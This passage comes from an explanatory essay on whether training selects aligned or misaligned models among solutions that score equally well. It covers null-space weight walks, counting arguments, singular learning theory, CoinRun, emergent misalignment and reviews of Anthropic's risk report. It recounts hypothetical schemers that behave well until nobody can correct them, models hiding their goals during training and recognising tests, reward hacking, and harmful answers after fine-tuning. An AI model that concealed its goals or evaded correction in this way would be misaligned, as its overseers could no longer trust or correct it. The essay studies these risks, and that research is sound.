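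Large networks need more care, because a direction that is flat at one point may not stay flat. The method therefore repeats these steps:

1. Take a small step in a flat direction.
2. Use a few steps of gradient descent to bring the outputs back towards those of the original network on a fixed set of inputs.
3. If the outputs still differ too much, recalculate the flat directions at the new position.

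The researchers can choose flat directions at random or steer towards a property they want, such as internal activity unlike the original's. They first tried this on small recurrent networks that had to remember three binary values. The original networks stored the eight possible memories as eight stable points, where the hidden activity stayed still. After a random walk through the flat directions, these points disappeared. The activity kept drifting within eight separate regions, mostly in ways that did not affect the output, and accuracy stayed above 99.9%. Some networks from steered walks did worse in other conditions. One was less robust to disturbances in its activity, and another's memory drifted over long delays.

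They also steered a vision transformer with 22 million parameters away from its original representations. The weights changed by only 1.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. Yet by CKA, the new network was less similar to the original than seven other trained models were, and even less similar than an untrained transformer. The nearest-neighbour score fell too. Images with the most similar representations in the new network still tended to share content and colour, but no longer spatial layout.

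The study gives good evidence that different computations exist close to an ordinary solution. The memory networks are the clearest case, because the researchers examined how the activity changed over time. The transformer result is harder to interpret, since a similarity score can fall because of activity that has little effect on later layers. Like the poisoning experiments, the steered search shows that unusual solutions exist nearby, but not that training often reaches them. The method also preserves outputs only approximately and on a limited set of inputs, so some of the new networks may behave differently on other inputs.

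The results weaken the idea that networks converge because the task allows only one good representation. If that were so, such different representations should not be so easy to reach. Huang and colleagues suggest that training selects a narrow subset of the available solutions. In their experiments with image classifiers, wider networks had a larger share of flat directions, while other research has found that larger networks vary less from run to run. Larger networks may therefore have more alternatives nearby, though training reaches fewer of them.

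### A measurement that would decide

The most useful measurement for settling the disagreement would be how well networks with matching outputs learn something new from a few examples, and how far that learning carries over to related cases. Similarity scores can't settle it because networks can share a fault, and weight changes alone aren't enough because they don't show how a network learns.

Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two, four, eight or many more skulls, with an extra input that selects the skull. Researchers could then train the network on the left half of a new skull and measure its error on the right half. If that error fell steadily as the number of earlier skulls grew, more data would be reducing the fracture. If the network drew every earlier skull perfectly but still got the unseen half wrong, the case for the hypothesis would be much stronger.

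For large models, researchers could use the null-space method to make pairs with nearly the same outputs but different internal activity. They could then teach both models a new rule in one context and test whether they apply it in others. Models steered this way may be unusual, so researchers would also need to compare models from ordinary training runs. If ordinary models with matching outputs learned equally well, and steered ones did no better, internal differences would matter little in practice.

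Han and colleagues found that language models pretrained with more weight decay often did better after fine-tuning. This is the closest existing evidence, but the models they compared did not have matching outputs before fine-tuning.

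## Whether training could select a misaligned model that scores well

Two models with different goals can behave alike throughout training. One might pursue the goal its makers intended. The other, which researchers call misaligned, might pursue something else and behave well only while people are testing it or could still correct it. If both earn the same training score, the score gives no reason to prefer the first. The misaligned model would be an awkward kind of bad minimum because it would fail only in conditions unlike those in training.

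Here, a model has a "goal" if its behaviour tends to bring about a particular outcome across many situations, whether or not it has feelings or conscious desires.

### The case for concern

In a guest post for the blog Cold Takes, Cotra compares training a very capable model to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company the child has inherited. The child has no references or trusted advice to rely on. Some applicants are Saints, who want to help the child. Others are Sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are Schemers, who behave well until they control the company and then use it for their own ends.

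The child stands for people training a model more capable than they are, and hiring stands for gradient descent's search through possible models. The child can only set tests and watch the results. Asking applicants to explain their plans favours whoever sounds convincing, and a trial period favours whoever makes the child happiest or reports the most money. A Sycophant or a Schemer could pass both tests.

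Reward hacking shows that training can already produce something like the Sycophant. The Schemer is more speculative. Cotra describes how one might arise in a model that learns to design drugs:

1. Early in training, understanding chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model develops this understanding as a goal in itself.
2. As the model learns more about the world, it also learns that people are training it to design drugs.
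3. The model works out that openly pursuing its own goal would lead people to train that goal away. It therefore concentrates on designing good drugs until nobody can correct it.

From the third step on, training does little to constrain the model's goal. Many other goals would lead to the same behaviour, so replacing one with another would not change the loss, just as moving along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 does not change it in the two-feature example.

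Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue more generally in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that many different minds could perform well in training, and that most of them would steer towards something their makers never intended once they were powerful and in new circumstances. They also suggest that the outcome could be chaotic enough for two runs of the same training to produce different preferences.

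### Counting arguments

Some versions of this worry rest only on how many possible models of each kind there are. *Counting arguments in ai safety* explains that a counting argument starts from a space with many more Xs than Ys and concludes that, without a strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives an example. A schemer can get high reward with almost any long-term goal, while a model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" schemers that get high reward, so other things equal, we should expect training to select one.

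Belrose and Pope (2024) parody the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. By the same reasoning, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so a function that fits the training problems can still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others. If we picked such a function uniformly at random, its chance of getting ten particular unseen problems right would be about one in 10^43. Real networks generalise far better than this, so training can't resemble picking uniformly at random from the functions that fit.

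Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, treating all orientations of a die as equally likely would predict that dice often land on a corner.

Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals in particular. This makes most sense if a model has a separate "goal slot" that could hold almost anything, and general machinery for pursuing whatever the slot contains. They think this is an inefficient way to build a network, because the machinery has to remain useful for goals the network doesn't have. They expect training to produce habits suited to particular situations instead, and treat a goal as a summary of those habits.

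Even an explicit internal objective might not lead to scheming. Suppose a hospital's planning system generates many possible operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a malpractice lawsuit. Belrose and Pope argue that if the system generated more plans, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than eventually blackmail the hospital. This is a good reply to the claim that strong search implies scheming, but the system would still score well with the classifier while patients went without their operations.

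The parody seems right about raw counts. A sound argument would have to weight each possibility by how often training produces it, which is what the volume hypothesis is about. But held-out tests reveal overfitting, and researchers spent decades choosing networks and training methods that did well on those tests. They can't use the same process to remove scheming if their tests don't reveal it. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models generalised well on familiar data but behaved very differently elsewhere. The failure of the counting argument therefore removes one reason to expect a misaligned model without giving us a reason to expect the intended one.

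### The simplest goal that fits

A stronger reply to the worry is that common networks are biased towards simple functions. If this bias is strong, the number of complicated misaligned solutions matters little.

Belrose and Pope think this bias also counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed a subtle sign that nobody could stop it. They add that deep networks behave partly like collections of shallower ones, which might make long chains of internal reasoning hard to learn.

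The first of these arguments looks weaker now. In peralice's tentative test, a single sentence mentioning a benchmark made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat much less. This suggests that a model can learn to behave very differently in response to a small cue, though it isn't evidence of scheming. Models can also write out long chains of reasoning instead of completing them in a single pass through the network.

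The larger difficulty is that the simplest goal that fits the data may not be the intended one. Cotra imagines showing a network several red objects of the same shape and labelling them "thneebs". People would probably expect shape to define a thneeb, but a network would probably learn to identify thneebs by colour. Ilyas and others found in 2019 that image classifiers use patterns that look meaningless to people but help predict the label.

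It is unclear which goal would be simplest for a language model. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rough rule such as "say what gets approval" might be simpler. But a model that has read much of the internet already represents a lot about what people mean by honesty or harm. Using that knowledge could be a smaller change than building a new goal, especially if it happens before the model can plan around its own training. A goal's complexity depends on where training starts, so comparing the lengths of two goals' English descriptions isn't enough to tell which is simpler.

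### Fit against complexity

Singular learning theory, a mathematical framework that Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, gives the trade-off between fit and simplicity a precise form. It mostly concerns Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of training one network. With n examples and an average loss of L, the probability is proportional to a starting probability, called the prior, multiplied by e^(−nL). Adding this up over the region around a solution gives the region's total weight, and minus the logarithm of the total is the region's free energy:

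free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the loss per example at the solution, the logarithm is natural, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how complex the solution is. The region with the lower free energy is more probable.

The second term comes from the volume of weights that fit the data about as well as the solution. With n examples, weights whose loss is much more than 1/n above the solution's loss have little probability. The volume of the remaining weights shrinks roughly as n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n. If the loss is w², the weights within 1/n of the minimum loss form an interval of width 2/√n, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², they form a disc of area π/n, so λ is 1. The two-feature loss (1 − w₁ − w₂)² also has two weights, but it restricts them in only one direction, so λ is 1/2.

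Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 50, and solution B has a loss of 0.012 and λ = 20. A fits better but is more complex.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 355 | 150 | B |
| 10,000 | 561 | 304 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,576 | 1,430 | B |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,276 | A |

B is preferable while n/log n is less than the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, which is 30/0.002, or 15,000. This holds up to about 180,000 examples. The preference is strong on either side of that threshold. At 100,000 examples, B is about 10^63 times more probable than A. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which could move the threshold somewhat.

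The amount of data matters mainly because it determines how many examples distinguish the solutions. Suppose A and B behave alike on all but 0.1% of examples, and B's loss is higher by 2 on those. This gives the average difference of 0.002, and about 180 of the 180,000 examples at the crossing point distinguish the solutions. If only 0.01% of examples did, the crossing point would rise to about 2.2 million examples, about 220 of which would distinguish them. A developer who knew which cases to include could therefore have a large effect on training with a few hundred of them.

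A perfect Schemer would behave the same as the intended model on every training example, so the first term would be equal for both. More data of the same kind would never favour the intended model, and the result would depend on λ. The Schemer might have a simpler goal, but it would also need the means to recognise training and reason about it. We can't tell from the formula which effect is larger.

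### From the formula to trained models

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to alignment in *You Are What You Eat*, with B as a simple but misaligned solution and A as a complex but aligned one. They argue that training on limited data could produce a simplified version of what the developers wanted, even if the aligned solution is the unique best fit. With enough data, training would favour the aligned solution. They add that quantisation and pruning (removing weights) also trade accuracy for lower complexity and could make the problem worse.

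They acknowledge that this result may not carry over to ordinary training, because SGD follows a path to one setting of the weights, which need not be among the most probable under Bayesian inference. To connect the two, they suggest that later steps of SGD might behave like Bayesian inference with more examples, so that training first approaches a simple solution and then moves to a more accurate one.

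Carroll and others (2025) found this pattern in transformers that learned to do linear regression from examples in their input. Training first approached a simpler solution, with a lower estimated λ, then converged to a more complex one with a higher λ. The simpler solution generalised and the more complex one memorised, so the result supports the proposed mechanism in a small setting but not the assumption that the simple solution is the misaligned one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report no measurements of λ for aligned and misaligned models, so their argument shows that training could select a misaligned model but not how likely that is.

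They consider the objection that practical methods have worked so far without a theory of this kind. They answer that people first built steam engines by trial and error but needed thermodynamics to operate them safely at more extreme pressures. The analogy is reasonable, but it would apply equally well if some other theory turned out to be the useful one.

### A coin at the end of the level

A trained system can competently pursue the wrong goal. In a well-known early demonstration from 2022, Langosco and others used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels. The agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

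Langosco and others called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them for something other than collecting the coin. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward in training, like the two features that always agreed. When the researchers put the coin in random places in even a small share of the training levels, the agents missed it considerably less often, which fits the calculation about informative examples.

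The CoinRun result is now mostly of historical interest. The agent was small, had no information about people and could not recognise training, so the result has little bearing on whether a language model would scheme. Optimists can also point out that the fix was easy, though this was because the researchers already knew which two goals they had confused.

### Narrow training with broad effects

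In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Some of the models declared themselves to be Nazis. The key control used almost the same code but presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broad misalignment then disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the effect.

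Later experiments produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. In each case, the training data specified how the model should answer in one area but not how it should behave elsewhere. The models could have become harmful only in that area, but many became more harmful in general.

A simple example shows how training could select a misaligned model that scores well. Suppose the harmfulness of an answer is b + ms, where b is a general tendency, m is a tendency specific to medicine, and s runs from 0 for questions unrelated to medicine to 1 for medical ones. Fitting bad medical advice requires b + m = 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent increases b and m equally and ends at b = m = 0.5. The model is then fully harmful on medical questions and half as harmful on unrelated ones. The narrow solution, b = 0 and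 m = 1, fits the data just as well.

Suppose pretraining has given the model a strong general tendency that is easy to turn up, so harmfulness is 3b + ms. Gradient descent ends at b = 0.3 and m = 0.1, and the general tendency contributes 0.9 of the harm on medical questions. The sum of the squared weights is 0.1, compared with 1 for the narrow solution, so weight decay would also favour the broad solution. Also training on harmless answers to unrelated questions would force b to zero and remove the ambiguity.

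In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that Soligo and others found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, judging by efficiency and stability. To look for other minima, Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. If training could reach a less harmful minimum, some run should have had both a lower training loss and a clearly better alignment score than another.

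They found no such run. The differences between schedules shrank as they collected more answers, as one would expect if the differences were sampling noise. In most of their experiments, models that fitted the harmful data better were also more misaligned in general. This suggests that broad misalignment isn't an unlucky result that a different schedule would avoid. However, the search covered only one model and one data set and varied only the schedule, so there could still be a narrow solution that these runs didn't reach.

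### What the broad solution consists of

Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. On one account, pretraining on human writing teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on harmful answers makes a malicious one more prominent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports strong evidence for a version of this. It found a small set of directions, shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful data, in the model's internal activity before any fine-tuning. Removing activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding activity along them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

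*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that talk of an evil persona explains little. The researchers took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and used the original model's internal activity to measure each prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of models and data sets, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The spread of harmful answers was therefore partly predictable before training began.

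These correlations probably make the prediction look more precise than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer that gave the best result. For three of the four data sets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gave the model more room to be harmful.

They found other reasons to doubt that one general switch explains every case:

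- Changing the format of the training data, for example from advice to code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, although the content stayed the same.
- The directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on medical and financial advice (0.77, where 1 is a perfect match), but unrelated after medical advice and insecure code (−0.04).
- Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.
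- Models that received a prompt telling them to act as an evil character showed no relation between harm and distance, unlike the fine-tuned models.

The two accounts may be compatible. In the calculation above, the general tendency b affects every question, but harm still rises with similarity to the training data. Several data sets could also share a group of directions but use them differently. Finding out would require a single experiment with the same data, formats and tests.

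The effect is also less robust than early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers corrected for length, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for the broad spread is still contested, and introduces a benchmark that pairs each harmful data set with a harmless one of the same kind, which should help separate misalignment from other effects of fine-tuning.

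Emergent misalignment shows that training on a narrow task can change behaviour that nobody was testing, which supports part of the case for concern. But the misaligned models gave openly harmful answers, so ordinary questions revealed the problem. The result can also be encouraging, because if bad behaviours are linked inside a model, good ones may be too, and training on a limited set of good examples could have broad benefits.

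In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the result as slightly encouraging evidence about fairly weak models, but they don't think the correlation would hold for a superintelligent one. For example, a model's internal direction for "goodness" might give too much weight to social consensus, and pursuing that direction to an extreme could then be harmful. They also argue that a model can play a good character without that character controlling what the model does in every context.

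### What present tests can rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that it is "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and tests of their alignment.

Several lines of evidence are much stronger than one if they can fail independently. Suppose each of four results is ten times more likely if a model is aligned than if it isn't. If the results are independent, together they raise the odds that the model is aligned by a factor of 10,000. If all four would be falsely reassuring whenever a model recognises a test, the factor might be little more than 10. Anthropic lists as one of the argument's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than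 the company believes.

METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had removed the danger. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

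The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but METR says that its conclusions did not change and that the company redacted nothing. The judgement matters here because it separates reassurance based on a model's limited abilities from reassurance based on its goals. A model that can't do much harm is safe for now whatever its goals are, but that reassurance weakens as models improve.

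In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

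### What would change each side's mind

The essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could prove false. This is a fair criticism of an argument mainly about systems nobody has built, but parts of the disagreement can still be tested on current models.

People who expect training to find the intended goal should become more worried if ordinary training unintentionally produced a model that behaved well in tests but pursued a different, consistent aim when it had evidence that nobody was watching. The consistency would matter because unrelated bad habits fit Belrose and Pope's view quite well. The result would be more worrying if the behaviour became more common in larger models or survived training on the cases that revealed it.

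People who expect misaligned models should worry less if developers could predict a model's behaviour in new conditions from its training data, and outside testers confirmed the predictions with tests the developers had never seen. The conditions would have to include ones in which the model had real opportunities to escape correction, or at least strong evidence that it did. If developers also repeated the training with different random seeds, and the resulting models still behaved alike under large changes in conditions, that would count against the claim that preferences are chaotic, though the models could still all share the same fault.

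Both sides would learn from tests with planted faults. One team could train several models, give some of them hidden goals and ask another team to find those models without telling it how many there were. If the second team found most of them, a clean result on an ordinary model would be much more reassuring, provided the planted goals resemble those that might arise by accident. Frequent misses would show that passing the same checks means little.

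Researchers could test the free-energy argument in a game like CoinRun by varying the number of levels in which seeking the coin conflicts with seeking the end of the level. They would estimate λ for an agent with each goal, predict how many of these levels it should take to change the preferred goal, and then train new agents with SGD. If the predictions held for more complicated agents and tasks, developers would have some basis for deciding how much data of each kind they need. If SGD kept producing agents with a different goal from the one the formula predicted, the Bayesian result would be a poor guide to which goals training selects.
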